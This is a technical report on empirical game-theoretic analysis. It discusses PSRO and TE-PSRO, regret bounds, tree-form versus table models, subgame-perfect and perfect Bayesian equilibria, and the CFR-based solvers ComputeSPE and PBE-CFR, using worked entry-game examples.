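| Missing strategies | Search for the profile with the lowest true-game regret | The strategies and the tree | Even the best profile has high regret |
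| Coarsened information | Add omitted events to the tree, simulate and solve again | The trained networks | The lowest achievable regret falls |

The search in the second row is for the minimum-regret constrained profile that Wang and colleagues recommend. If that profile has near-zero regret but the solution has high regret, the strategies are good enough, and the problem is either the payoff estimates or the solver's choice of equilibrium. Simulating more games can distinguish these two, since extra data does not help a solver that picks a bad equilibrium of an accurate model.

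A high minimum may occur because the trained networks are inadequate or because the tree prevents players from switching between them at the right moment. Only the test in the third row distinguishes these causes. It takes a lot of computation because a larger tree has more paths to simulate, and a fair test needs enough extra runs to keep the noise at the same level.

Published experiments have not isolated coarsening in this way. In 2025, Konicki and colleagues tested TE-PSRO on a three-round card game in which each round starts with a chance event, and varied how many of the three events the tree could include. They expected more detail to help, but the trees with only the first event, or the first two, gave the lowest regret. They attribute this to the limit $M$, which allows few additions per epoch. When the tree includes a round's event, the program adds only a single action at each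 chosen information set in that round, but when the tree omits the event, the program adds a whole network that can respond to it. The coarser tree therefore gains more from each addition. They think a more detailed tree would do better without the limit. The runs also trained different strategies, so the result does not measure the effect of coarsening for a fixed set of networks.

A tree can also give a player too much information. The 2022 paper requires that players in the model never distinguish situations that they could not distinguish in the true game. But in the 2025 paper's bargaining illustration, player 2's information sets include the label of the network that player 1 used, while in the simulator player 2 sees the proposal but not the network. If two of player 1's networks make the same proposal, player 2 cannot exactly play a strategy in the true game that responds differently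 to them, and the model may overstate that strategy's payoff.

### Testing the bound of 2ε + γ

Payoff errors lead to a bound on regret. Suppose that no estimated payoff is off by more than $\varepsilon$ and that $\sigma$ is a $\gamma$-Nash equilibrium of the empirical game. For any deviation $\sigma_j'$ in the empirical game,

$$U_j(\sigma_j',\sigma_{-j}) \;\le\; \hat U_j(\sigma_j',\sigma_{-j}) + \varepsilon \;\le\; \hat U_j(\sigma) + \gamma + \varepsilon \;\le\; U_j(\sigma) + \gamma + 2\varepsilon.$$

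The deviation may be worth up to $\varepsilon$ more than estimated, and the player's current strategy up to $\varepsilon$ less, so the gain is at most $2\varepsilon + \gamma$. With an exact solver ($\gamma = 0$), each player's gain is at most 0.38 for the table, whose error in the example above is 0.19, and at most 0.12 for the tree, whose error is 0.06. Summed over two players, the bounds are 0.76 and 0.24.

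Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, proved a result of this kind for two games that have the same players and strategies and differ only in their payoffs. They assume that the analyst knows every player's strategy set and has to estimate only the payoffs, so no strategies are missing and the bound covers every deviation.

PSRO does not meet this assumption, because the empirical game contains only a few of the true game's strategies. The error $\varepsilon$ covers only those, so the argument bounds the inside gain but not the outside gain. In the four-strategy game near the start of the report, an analyst with strategies 1, 2 and 3 and exact payoffs has $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\gamma = 0$, so the bound is zero. Yet each player could gain 5 by switching to strategy 4.

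Konicki and colleagues deal with this by stating the bound for when PSRO terminates. They argue that PSRO stops when no player has a best response outside its strategy set, so the best deviation in the restricted set must also be the best in the true game. The argument requires exact best responses and a run that isn't cut short.

The bound also requires that $\sigma$ be the profile PSRO was training against when it stopped, which the statement omits. Take the game described earlier, in which A and B tie, C beats A by 1 and B beats C by 1. Suppose the empirical game contains only A and B, with no payoff error, and the meta-strategy solver returns the profile where both players play B. No strategy does better against B, so PSRO stops, and the bound of zero holds for this profile. The profile where both play A is also an exact equilibrium of the empirical game, but the bound fails for it because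 each player could gain 1 by switching to C. This problem can arise whenever the evaluation solver differs from the meta-strategy solver, for example if a run trains against subgame-perfect equilibria and scores a plain Nash equilibrium.

A version that holds for every profile adds the outside gain, here written $\eta_j$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_j(\sigma) \;\le\; 2\varepsilon + \gamma + \eta_j(\sigma).$$

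Simulating the existing strategies more often can shrink $\varepsilon$ but gives no information about $\eta_j$. Estimating $\eta_j$ requires searching for better strategies in the true game, which is the same search used to measure regret. The bound can help decide how many games to simulate, but it cannot replace measuring regret.

McAleer and colleagues prove that if XDO's best responses are within $\varepsilon_1$ of optimal and its solver finds an $\varepsilon_2$-equilibrium of the restricted game, the final profile is an $(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)$-equilibrium of the full game. The bound has no term for payoff noise because this version of XDO uses the exact game. When a neural network supplies the responses, $\varepsilon_1$ is unknown. The 2025 bargaining runs of TE-PSRO stopped after 30 epochs, or earlier if the new networks improved on the current solution by no more than 0.1.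 An early stop shows only that those networks gained little over the current solution.

### Comparing trees and tables in experiments

The 2022 paper compared trees with tables on three games. In all three, the simulator added normally distributed noise with variance 0.1 to the payoffs.

| Game | Structure | Information sets | Chance events the tree could include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 moves, A or B occurs, player 2 responds; ten actions per move | 1 and 2 | The only one |
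| 2 | Game 1, then a second chance event and a second move by player 1 | 21 and 2 | The first, or both |
| 3 | Three rounds, each with a chance event and a move by each player | 3,652 each | The first, the first two, or all three |

Konicki and colleagues allotted 500 simulated plays per round of PSRO in games 1 and 2, and 5,000 in game 3. They started each method from 25 randomly chosen profiles and averaged the results. They computed exact best responses in games 1 and 2. Game 3 was too large for that, so they used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action.

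Konicki and colleagues first measured payoff error, the average absolute difference between true and estimated payoffs over all players and strategy combinations in the current empirical game. The tree had significantly lower error than the table in all three games. Including just one chance event reduced the error dramatically, and including more reduced it further. In game 3 the table's error grew with the number of strategies because the budget stayed the same. The tree's error settled quickly, which they attribute to the small number of actions at each information set. Q-learning soon found a response for every information set that play could reach, and the tree stopped growing.

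This measure is an average, but the $\varepsilon$ in the regret bound is the largest error for any profile, so the measured values cannot be used as $\varepsilon$. The two methods may also have added different strategies as they ran, so their averages in later rounds can cover different strategy combinations.

The second experiment measured the true-game regret of the profile that the meta-strategy solver returned in each round. On average, the tree reached regret at least as low as the table's in fewer rounds. The advantage was clearest in games 2 and 3, and grew as the tree included more chance events. In game 1 the standard errors overlapped, mainly because the table's regret varied widely in early rounds, but Konicki and colleagues report that the improvement was statistically significant in a one-sided test.

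The game 3 result is harder to interpret than the others. The table runs used an exact equilibrium solver, but the tree was too large for it, so the tree runs used counterfactual regret minimization, an iterative method that finds approximate equilibria. As the previous section explained, changing the solver can change the measured regret even when the strategies are the same. Konicki and colleagues ran the tree version of game 2 with both solvers, which gives a partial check, but game 3 has no such comparison.

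The tree version's advantage in rounds did not always make it faster. In game 2, the table version always finished within 6 minutes, while the tree version took between 3 minutes and 5 hours, depending on the solver. In game 3, the table version took between 4 and 90 minutes, and the tree version finished within an hour.

The 2025 bargaining experiments again compared TE-PSRO with PSRO using a payoff table, this time with networks as actions and a limit on how many information sets per player could gain a new network in each epoch. TE-PSRO reached lower regret for every combination of training and evaluation solver, even when the limit was one.

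## Subgame perfection and the failures that regret at the start cannot see

Every regret figure so far measures what a player could gain by changing its strategy before the game starts. When players take turns, a profile can have zero regret by this measure and still include moves that a player would regret if it had to make them. Researchers can look for such moves in an empirical game in tree form.

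### An equilibrium that rests on a threat

Player 1 is a firm that may enter player 2's market. If it stays out, each player gets 2. If it enters, player 2 can fight, which gives both players 0, or share the market, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1.

```
Player 1 -- stay out -------------------- 2, 2
         |
         \- enter -- Player 2 -- fight -- 0, 0
                              |
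                              \- share -- 3, 1
```

In the profile "stay out, fight", player 1 gets 2 and would get 0 by entering. Player 2 gets 2 whatever it plans to do after entry, because entry never happens. Neither player can gain by deviating, so even an exact best-response calculation in the true game gives zero regret. But if player 1 did enter, player 2 would get 0 by fighting and 1 by sharing, so it would share if it were free to reconsider. Game theorists call its plan to fight a non-credible threat.

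| Profile | Player 1's regret | Player 2's regret | Player 2's regret once player 1 has entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out, fight | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay out, fight half the time | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stay out, share | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter, fight | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Enter, share | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows that player 2 can keep player 1 out without threatening to fight every time. If player 2 fights with probability $f$, player 1 earns $3(1-f)$ by entering, which is at most 2 when $f$ is at least 1/3. The game therefore has infinitely many equilibria in which player 1 stays out, and a Nash solver may return any of them.

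Whether a threat is credible depends on the payoffs. *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) uses a version in which the existing firm gets 3 by fighting and 2 by not fighting. The firm would therefore carry out the threat, so an equilibrium that relies on it is sound.

### Subgames and worst-case subgame regret

A subgame is a part of the tree that can be played as a game of its own. It starts at a position that is alone in its information set, so the player to move there knows where it is. It contains everything that can follow that position, and no information set lies partly inside it and partly outside. The whole game is a subgame, and any smaller one is a proper subgame. The entry game has one proper subgame, which starts after player 1 enters.

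A subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE), introduced by Reinhard Selten in 1965, is a profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. The entry game's only SPE is "enter, share". In a finite game where players see every earlier move, backward induction finds SPEs by picking the best action at the last decisions, then using the resulting payoffs to choose the actions before them. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) proves that the possible runs of this procedure produce exactly the game's SPEs in pure strategies. Ties can lead to several SPEs. If sharing also gave player 2 nothing, "stay out, fight" would be subgame-perfect too.

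To measure how far a profile is from an SPE, researchers start play at the root of each subgame, leave the strategies as they are and calculate the regret there. The largest result is the worst-case subgame regret, which Konicki and colleagues used in 2025 to check their solvers:

$$\max_{h}\; \sum_j \mathrm{Reg}_j(\sigma \,|\, h),$$

where $h$ runs over the roots of all subgames, including the start of the game. It is 1 for "stay out, fight" and 0 for "enter, share".

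Ordinary regret puts some limit on subgame regret, but the limit weakens as the subgame becomes less likely. A player can always deviate inside one subgame and nowhere else, so

$$\mathrm{Reg}_j(\sigma) \;\ge\; r(h,\sigma)\,\mathrm{Reg}_j(\sigma\,|\,h),$$

where $r(h,\sigma)$ is the probability that play reaches $h$. If player 1 enters by mistake once in a hundred games and player 2 always fights, player 2's regret from the start is only 0.01, although its regret after entry is 1. When the probability is zero, regret at the start puts no limit on how badly a player may act in the subgame.

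### When a deployed strategy meets its unreached positions

A non-credible threat can make sense for a program. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) suggests viewing the player as someone who chooses a computer program to play the game and then leaves. If nobody can change the program, and player 1 knows this and never errs, the threat works and player 2 earns 2 instead of the 1 it would get by sharing. Regret at the start is then the right measure of player 2's strategy.

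These conditions may not hold after deployment. Suppose a fraction $a$ of opponents enter against a fighting program, and a fraction $b$ enter against a sharing program. The fighting program earns $2(1-a)$ on average and the sharing program earns $2(1-b)+b = 2-b$. Fighting earns more only if $a$ is less than $b/2$, so the threat must keep out more than half of the firms that would otherwise enter. If opponents cannot see the program's strategy, $a$ equals $b$, and sharing is better whenever anyone enters.

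The danger is smaller in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy never earns less than the value of the game. Poor play after an opponent's mistake only wastes the chance to profit from it.

That protection applies to an equilibrium of the full game, and a strategy computed in a partial model may lack it. Poker programs often start with a rough strategy for the whole game, then re-solve the current part in more detail during play. To keep the new solution safe, they solve a modified version of that part, in which the opponent may stop and take what it would have earned against the rough strategy. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that different equilibria of the modified game can differ greatly in exploitability in the full game. An equilibrium may contain bad moves at positions that are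 never reached in the modified game but are reached in the full game.

In one example, player 2 secretly picks heads or tails. Player 1 then either guesses, earning 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, or forfeits and gets −1. The rough strategy forfeits half the time and otherwise guesses heads, and it has an exploitability of 1. In the modified game, player 2 gains nothing by playing on against this strategy, so the strategy is part of an equilibrium even though forfeiting is always a mistake. If player 2 must play on with some small probability, forfeiting lowers player 1's expected payoff, and the equilibrium excludes it. Any strategy that never forfeits has an exploitability of at most 0.5. In experiments on standard benchmark games, forcing small probabilities in this way reduced the exploitability of the overall strategy by more than 50% in some cases.

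### Why hidden information weakens subgame perfection

Now suppose player 1 can enter by land or by sea, and player 2 learns only that entry has happened. Both routes give the same payoffs as entry did before, so nothing strategically important has changed. But the two positions after entry now form one information set. A subgame cannot start at either position without splitting that set, so the game no longer has a proper subgame.

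Every Nash equilibrium of such a game is subgame-perfect, so "stay out, fight" qualifies, with a worst-case subgame regret of zero, even though fighting earns player 2 less than sharing on either route. *Using Simulated Annealing to Calculate the Trembles of Trembling Hand Perfection* notes that Selten recognized this weakness. His 1975 remedy, perfect equilibrium, requires an equilibrium to survive small mistakes by the opponents. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) explains that these mistakes give every action some positive probability.

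Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, or PBE, instead gives each player beliefs. At every information set the player assigns a probability to each position it might be in, and the player must act optimally given those probabilities. If $\mu(h\,|\,I)$ is the believed probability of position $h$ in information set $I$, the player's believed payoff there is

$$U_j^B(\sigma,\mu\,|\,I) = \sum_{h\in I}\mu(h\,|\,I)\,U_j(\sigma\,|\,h).$$

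In the game with two routes, player 2 expects a payoff of 1 from sharing and 0 from fighting, whatever it believes about the route. "Stay out, fight" is therefore not a PBE.

The corresponding measure is worst-case local regret, the most a player could gain in expected payoff, given their beliefs, by changing their action at any one information set. For "stay out, fight" it is 1.

### Which beliefs a player may hold

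If player 1 enters by land 90% of the time and by sea otherwise, player 2 must believe that an entry was by land with probability 90% and by sea with probability 10%. These beliefs follow from Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of reaching a position by the probability of reaching its information set. But if player 1 never enters, both probabilities are zero, and the rule leaves player 2's beliefs undefined.

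Whether a threat is credible can depend on the answer. Suppose player 2 now earns 3 from fighting an entrant that came by sea, while every other payoff stays the same. If player 2 believes in the sea route with probability $q$, fighting earns $3q$ and sharing earns 1, so fighting is best when $q$ is at least 1/3. "Stay out, fight" is then a PBE if we accept such a belief.

Theorists have restricted these beliefs in several ways. Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed in 1982, requires them to be the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives when every action has positive probability. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, objects that this condition is typically hard to verify and that its meaning is unclear. Weak sequential equilibrium avoids the difficulty by leaving beliefs unrestricted at points that play never reaches, but Bonanno notes that it then does not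 guarantee subgame perfection.

Bonanno's version of PBE, which Konicki and colleagues adopted in 2026, lies in between. It requires a single ranking of all positions by plausibility. A position reached by an action with positive probability is as plausible as the one before it, and a position reached by an action with zero probability is less plausible. Within an information set, a player may assign positive probability only to the most plausible positions. The condition is called AGM-consistency, after the logicians Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose theory of belief revision it uses.

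Suppose player 1 first decides whether to enter and then picks a route, and its strategy is to stay out but to go by land if it did enter. Entry would surprise player 2, but it would not contradict the plan to go by land. The land position is therefore more plausible than the sea position, and player 2 must be certain of it. Fighting then earns 0, so the threat to fight fails.

Konicki and colleagues' definition requires Bayes' rule only at information sets that play reaches. Elsewhere, the ranking decides which positions a player may believe in, but not in what proportions. Suppose player 1 stays out but plans to go by land with probability 0.9 and by sea with probability 0.1 if it enters. Both positions are equally plausible, so the definition allows player 2 to believe in each with probability 1/2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. Player 2 then expects 1.5 from fighting and 1 from sharing, so it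 fights, and player 1 would get 0 on either route. The profile satisfies the definition with a worst-case local regret of zero.

However, it is not subgame-perfect. Because player 1 now picks the route in a separate step, a proper subgame starts after it decides to enter. In that subgame, fighting actually earns player 2 $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ and sharing earns 1, so the subgame regret is 0.7. Applying Bayes' rule again after the surprise would remove this regret, since player 2 would then assign the routes probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Bonanno's textbook treats Bayesian consistency and AGM-consistency as separate topics. Under the looser wording, both worst-case regrets are worth checking.

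### Counterfactual regret minimization

The algorithms for both refinements build on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues published in 2007. CFR passes through the game tree many times, starting with every player choosing at random. On each pass, it does the following at every information set.

1. It calculates how much more each action would have earned than the current strategy did.
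2. It multiplies this difference by the probability that chance and the opponents lead play to the information set, as *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) sets out, and adds the result to a running total for the action.
3. It chooses each action in the next round in proportion to its total, ignoring negative totals. Totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0.

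After the last round, CFR returns the average of the strategies it used. At each information set, it weights each round's strategy by the probability that the player's own choices in that round lead there.

Both weights remove the incentive to play well at decision points that play doesn't reach. We can see this by adding one move to the entry game. After a fight, player 1 can resist, which leaves both players with 0 as before, or retreat, which gives −1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. Player 1 should resist, so player 2 should share and player 1 should enter.

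CFR doesn't find this solution. In the first round, player 1 resists only half the time, so player 2 earns 1.5 on average by fighting and 1 by sharing. Player 1 earns 1.25 by entering and 2 by staying out. From the second round on, player 2 fights and player 1 stays out. Because player 1 no longer enters, player 2's regret totals stop changing. Player 1 does learn to resist, but these later strategies have zero weight in its average because it never reaches that decision when it stays out. The average strategies therefore approach "stay out, fight", followed by an even split between resisting and retreating. Player 1's regret from the start approaches zero, but its worst-case subgame regret approaches 0.5, since it gets −0.5 after a fight and could get 0.

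### ComputeSPE: solving from the end of the tree

Konicki and colleagues' 2025 algorithm, ComputeSPE, extends backward induction to trees with hidden information. It adapts an approach that Marek Kaminski published in 2019.

1. It searches the tree for subgame roots, testing each position against the definition above.
2. It arranges the roots by height. Subgames with no smaller subgame inside them have height 1, and the whole game has the greatest height.
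3. It solves every subgame of height 1 with an ordinary Nash solver.
4. It moves up one height at a time. In each larger subgame it keeps the solutions already found and solves only for the information sets that remain.

In the extended entry game, player 1's choice after a fight has height 1, and the solver picks "resist". Player 2's choice has height 2, and the solver picks "share" because fighting now leads to a fixed payoff of 0. At height 3, player 1 enters because entering gives 3 and staying out gives 2.

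In their experiments, Konicki and colleagues used a form of CFR as the Nash solver. It starts each subgame with all reach probabilities set to 1, so it doesn't matter how unlikely play in the larger game is to reach that subgame. When it gets to an information set that is already solved, it uses the stored payoff and goes no further.

A direct version of Kaminski's approach would check every combination of subgame strategies, which takes time exponential in the size of the game. But ComputeSPE takes time proportional to $T$ times the number of positions, if the solver passes through each part of the tree at most $T$ times. This excludes the time spent searching for subgame roots, which may examine the same position again for each position that precedes it.

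Errors can build up as the solver works toward the root. Suppose the solver leaves each player with regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each piece it solves. A player who deviates in a subgame of height 2 can gain up to $\varepsilon$ from the new piece and up to $\varepsilon$ more from the fixed solutions below it. At height $k$, each player's regret can reach $k\varepsilon$, so a tree with many nested subgames needs a more accurate solver.

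### PBE-CFR: regret with beliefs in place of reach

PBE-CFR, from Konicki and colleagues' 2026 paper, changes how CFR weights regret. At each information set, it calculates regret from the payoff expected under the player's beliefs, without weighting by the probability that the opponents lead play there. It also leaves the player's own reach probability out of the final averaging. The algorithm therefore keeps learning at every information set, including those that play never reaches.

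PBE-CFR also recalculates the beliefs after each round. It uses Bayes' rule at information sets that the current strategies reach. At the others, it ranks the positions by plausibility and divides the belief equally among the most plausible ones.

In the extended entry game, player 2 again prefers to fight after the first round. In the second round player 1 would resist, so fighting earns 0 and sharing earns 1. PBE-CFR counts this difference in full even though player 1 is staying out. Player 2 shares three quarters of the time in round 3 and always from round 4 on. Player 1 responds more slowly because its total for entering is far below zero, but it always enters from round 8 on.

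The extra computation is moderate. Ranking the positions multiplies the worst-case running time by up to the square of the largest number of actions at any information set. In the experiments, PBE-CFR usually took longer than CFR, but the two running times were of the same order of magnitude.

### How accurate the solvers were

Konicki and colleagues tested ComputeSPE on the empirical games that TE-PSRO produced for the previous section's bargaining game (Bargain) and three-round card game (GenGoof4). They used TE-PSRO here only to generate larger and larger test games. They solved each empirical game with CFR in one set of runs and with ComputeSPE in the other, then calculated the worst-case subgame regret of each solution.

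The ComputeSPE solutions had far lower worst-case subgame regret than the CFR solutions. The vertical axis of their plot is about 1,000 times finer for Bargain and about 10 times finer for GenGoof4. These factors compare the scales of the plots, so they only roughly indicate the ratio between the regrets, but they do show that CFR did not arrive at subgame-perfect equilibria by chance. Worst-case subgame regret also rose as the trees grew. Some increase is to be expected, since a larger tree has more subgames where regret can be high.

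The smaller advantage in GenGoof4 may come from its hidden moves. Player 2 never sees player 1's current action, so each round effectively contains a simultaneous-move game, and the CFR step inside ComputeSPE has to find a mixed equilibrium for it. In Bargain, most information sets in large parts of the empirical trees contained a single position, and such sets are easier to solve.

To test PBE-CFR, Konicki and colleagues used a variant of the card game in which player 2 sees player 1's action but neither player sees the chance event before moving. They generated about 1,200 empirical games from the version with four actions per move (PrivateGenGoof4) and about 800 from the version with five (PrivateGenGoof5). Payoffs were on the order of 10. The table shows the worst-case local regret, averaged over the games.

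| Rounds of PBE-CFR | PrivateGenGoof4 | PrivateGenGoof5 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

These regrets are about a thousandth of a typical payoff, so on average no single change of action would gain a player much according to its own beliefs. But regret fell slowly after the first 1,000 rounds. Ten times as many rounds cut it by 30% in the smaller game and 15% in the larger one, compared with the 68% expected if it shrank with the inverse square root of the number of rounds, as the theoretical bound does. Some of the empirical games may have an error that further rounds do not remove, and an average over hundreds of games cannot show how large it is in the worst of them.

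The experiment also lacks a baseline for accuracy. Konicki and colleagues ran CFR on the same games but compared only its running time, not its worst-case local regret. The figures therefore show that PBE-CFR is accurate by that measure, but not how much it improves on an ordinary solver.

### What the guarantees cover

Konicki and colleagues prove that ComputeSPE finds an SPE of any finite game, including games with hidden information, provided that its solver returns a Nash equilibrium of each piece. CFR guarantees this only in two-player zero-sum games, and the bargaining and card games in these experiments are not zero-sum.

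In other games, CFR is guaranteed to approach only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of strategies from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed strategy of its own. The distribution may require the players to coordinate their choices, which they cannot do if each draws at random independently. Averaging each player's strategy separately loses this coordination, so the result need not be a Nash equilibrium.

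*Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (Sychrovský, Solinas and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. In a family of small matrix games with payoffs mostly of 0 and 1, CFR brought every player's regret below 0.01 in 78% of the games after 16,384 rounds, and below 0.001 in only 9%. In two-player Leduc poker, made non-zero-sum by altering the payoffs for ties, CFR never brought regret below 0.01, even after 262,144 rounds. A faster variant, CFR+, did so in all the poker games but in only 9% of the matrix games.

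CFR can still do well without a guarantee. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) notes that CFR's average strategy has performed well against people and competing programs in non-zero-sum games. The practical remedy is to measure the regret of every solution inside the empirical game, both from the start and in each subgame. This takes little computation because the solver already has the whole tree. If the regret from the start is well above zero, the solution isn't an approximate Nash equilibrium, whichever solver produced it.

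The proof for PBE-CFR also covers only two-player zero-sum games. It bounds the local regret at an information set by $\Delta|A|/\sqrt{T}$, where $\Delta$ is the range of the player's payoffs, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $T$ is the number of rounds. With a payoff range of 30 and four actions, the bound after 500 rounds is 5.4, hundreds of times the measured values. Guaranteeing a local regret of 0.01 would take 144 million rounds.

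Two steps of the proof need more support. The proof takes it as true by definition that the regret of the averaged strategy is at most the regret averaged over the rounds. In a one-move zero-sum game, these two quantities are guaranteed to be equal only when summed over both players. One player's averaged strategy can therefore have more regret than that player's average over the rounds, and the bound holds only up to a factor of two. In longer games, the beliefs and later moves also change from round to round, which the proof does not address.

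The proof also extends its result from single changes of action to changes of whole plans. This step is valid if a player's beliefs at later information sets follow by Bayes' rule from its beliefs at earlier ones. Dividing belief equally among plausible positions does not ensure this. The measured local regrets are therefore better evidence of accuracy than the theorem, though they also depend on the beliefs the algorithm assigns.

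All of these checks take place inside the empirical game. Suppose the empirical version of the entry game contains only one trained policy for player 2, which fights after entry. "Stay out, fight" is then subgame-perfect in the model, with a worst-case subgame regret of zero, because player 2 has no option to share. In the true game, player 2's regret after entry is still 1. Finding it would require training a best response for player 2 in games that start after entry, because player 1 never enters when training starts from the beginning of the game.

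The model may have subgames that the true game lacks. In Bargain, a player can reveal whether its outside offer is high or low, but not the exact offer. Once both players have done so, their private information counts as known in the empirical tree, and a proper subgame can start. But if the players know their own exact offers, each stays uncertain about the other's until the end, and the true game has no proper subgame. Low subgame regret in the model then does not correspond to any subgame of the true game.

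## Why the training target affects the path to zero regret

Under ideal conditions, PSRO stops only at an equilibrium of the true game, whether it trains against plain Nash equilibria or subgame-perfect ones. The choice of target affects which strategies a run finds and how many epochs it needs. These differences matter because real runs usually end before they reach an equilibrium.

### The stopping argument

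Suppose the learner always finds a true best response, the payoffs in the empirical game are exact, and the target is a Nash equilibrium of that game. Each epoch then ends in one of two ways.

- No player's best response earns more than the player's strategy in the target. The target then has zero regret in the true game, so it is a Nash equilibrium there, and the run stops.
- Some player's best response earns more. The empirical game cannot already contain this response, because the target would then have positive regret in the empirical game. The epoch adds a new strategy, and the run continues.

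A finite game has finitely many strategies, so the run must eventually stop, and it can stop only at zero regret. This argument covers SPE and PBE targets as well as Nash targets, because every SPE and every PBE is a Nash equilibrium. In each case it guarantees only a Nash equilibrium of the true game. A run with SPE targets can still stop at an equilibrium that relies on an empty threat if the model lacks the reply that would show the threat is empty.

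The run is guaranteed to make progress only because the training target is an equilibrium of the model. Fictitious play trains against an equal mixture, so it lacks this guarantee. In the earlier three-strategy example, it added a second copy of strategy 3 while its regret was still positive.

Double oracle can also need exponentially many epochs in extensive-form games under certain rules for breaking ties between best responses, according to a 2024 result by Zhang and Sandholm that Bighashdel and colleagues cite.

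TE-PSRO, as Konicki and colleagues ran it in 2025, drops all the ideal conditions.

| Ideal condition | What TE-PSRO does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best responses | Trains a deep Q-network | The learner misses a profitable deviation, and the run stops too early |
| Exact payoffs | Averages a limited number of simulated games | The target is not a true equilibrium of the model, so the "new" response may add nothing |
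| The whole response joins the model | Adds the response at up to $M$ information sets per player | A deviation that needs changes at several sets may still be missing in the next epoch |
| The model keeps everything the players can see | Merges many situations into one information set | Players cannot switch between existing networks at the right moment, so the run has to train another network |

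According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO with Nash targets reaches an equilibrium of a finite game even when responses are learned, given enough rounds, as long as the learner always has some chance of finding a profitable deviation when one exists. But this guarantee doesn't establish which target will get closer to equilibrium in a run of 30 epochs.

### A threat that the model never tests

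Konicki and colleagues' intuition for preferring SPE targets is that an equilibrium of the empirical game that contains a non-credible threat may be especially exploitable in the true game, which would make it a poor guide to new strategies. They add that confirming and explaining the advantage will take more work.

An extension of the entry game, made up for this report, shows how this could happen. The empirical game is the entry game from the previous section. The true game adds a second way for player 1 to enter, called B. Player 2 sees that player 1 has entered but not how, so its trained policies, "fight" and "share", apply to B as well. The table gives two possible sets of payoffs for B, with player 1's payoff first.

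| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Enter | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| B, if it exploits fighting | 5, 0 | 1, 3 |
| B, if it exploits sharing | 1, 3 | 5, 0 |

Without B, "stay out, fight" is a Nash equilibrium and "enter, share" is the only SPE. Their regrets in the true game depend on B:

| Target | Regret if B exploits fighting | Regret if B exploits sharing |
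|---|---|---|
| Stay out, fight | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 |
| Enter, share | 0 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

If B exploits fighting, the SPE is already an equilibrium of the true game, so a run that trains against it stops at once. A run that trains against "stay out, fight" finds B and adds it to the model. Whichever way player 1 enters, player 2 now earns more by sharing than by fighting, and the only equilibrium of the enlarged model is "enter, share". Because of the empty threat, the run uses an extra epoch to add a strategy that the final equilibrium doesn't use.

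If B exploits sharing, the SPE run is the one that needs another epoch. Once the model includes B, every equilibrium has player 1 staying out and player 2 fighting with a probability of at least 3/4. The threat to fight looked empty because the model left out B, but it is credible in the true game. Player 1 earns more from B than from ordinary entry whatever player 2 does, so player 2 should expect an entrant to use B. Against B, player 2 earns 3 by fighting and nothing by sharing.

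In this case, the run that trains against "stay out, fight" stops immediately and never finds B. If researchers then score its final empirical game with an SPE solver, the solver returns "enter, share", which has a regret of 2, even though the run stopped at a true equilibrium.

A plain Nash solver might also have returned "enter, share". Even in zero-sum games, solvers differ in which equilibrium they find. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) measures where solutions lie within the set of equilibria on a single scale. In Kuhn poker, a variant of CFR scored 0.07, fictitious play 0.20 and a third method 0.18, all with an exploitability of 0.01 or less. Training toward Nash can therefore mean training toward different equilibria, and a comparison with SPE depends on which solver supplies the Nash equilibrium.

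No general theorem favors either target. Zhang and colleagues consider solvers that use only the payoffs of the strategies found so far. They prove that for any such solver, any starting strategy and any number $N$, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ strategies per player in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. The result also applies to SPE solvers, because the games in the proof have a single simultaneous move and so no proper subgames, which makes an SPE solver the same as a Nash solver.

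Progress can be slow because of the solver rather than the game. Zhang and colleagues show that another solver finishes quickly on some of these games. If the game has 100 strategies and an equilibrium that mixes three of them, this solver needs at most five rounds. But it is not a practical alternative, because it has to know the payoffs of strategies that the run has not found yet.

The best evidence for the exploitable-threat explanation is indirect. Wang and Wellman found in 2023 that solvers whose targets had lower regret in the true game also tended to explore strategies better. If SPE targets usually have lower true-game regret than plain Nash targets, they should also tend to explore better. A direct test would compute both equilibria from the same empirical games and compare their true-game regrets.

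However, the target's regret doesn't fully determine what the run learns. When B exploits fighting, player 1's best response is B whenever player 2 fights with probability above 2/7. "Stay out" has a regret of 1/3 when combined with fighting one time in three and a regret of 3 when combined with certain fighting, but both targets lead the run to add B. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, if a mixture has a single best response, that response is also best against all sufficiently similar mixtures. Two solvers therefore produce different strategies only if their targets differ enough to change the best response.

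### What the learner sees

The target also determines the learner's training data. Only the learner tries out different actions during training, so it can practice at a position only as often as the others' strategies lead there. If they lead there in one game out of a thousand, the learner reaches the position about ten times in 10,000 training games, even if its own moves always head that way.

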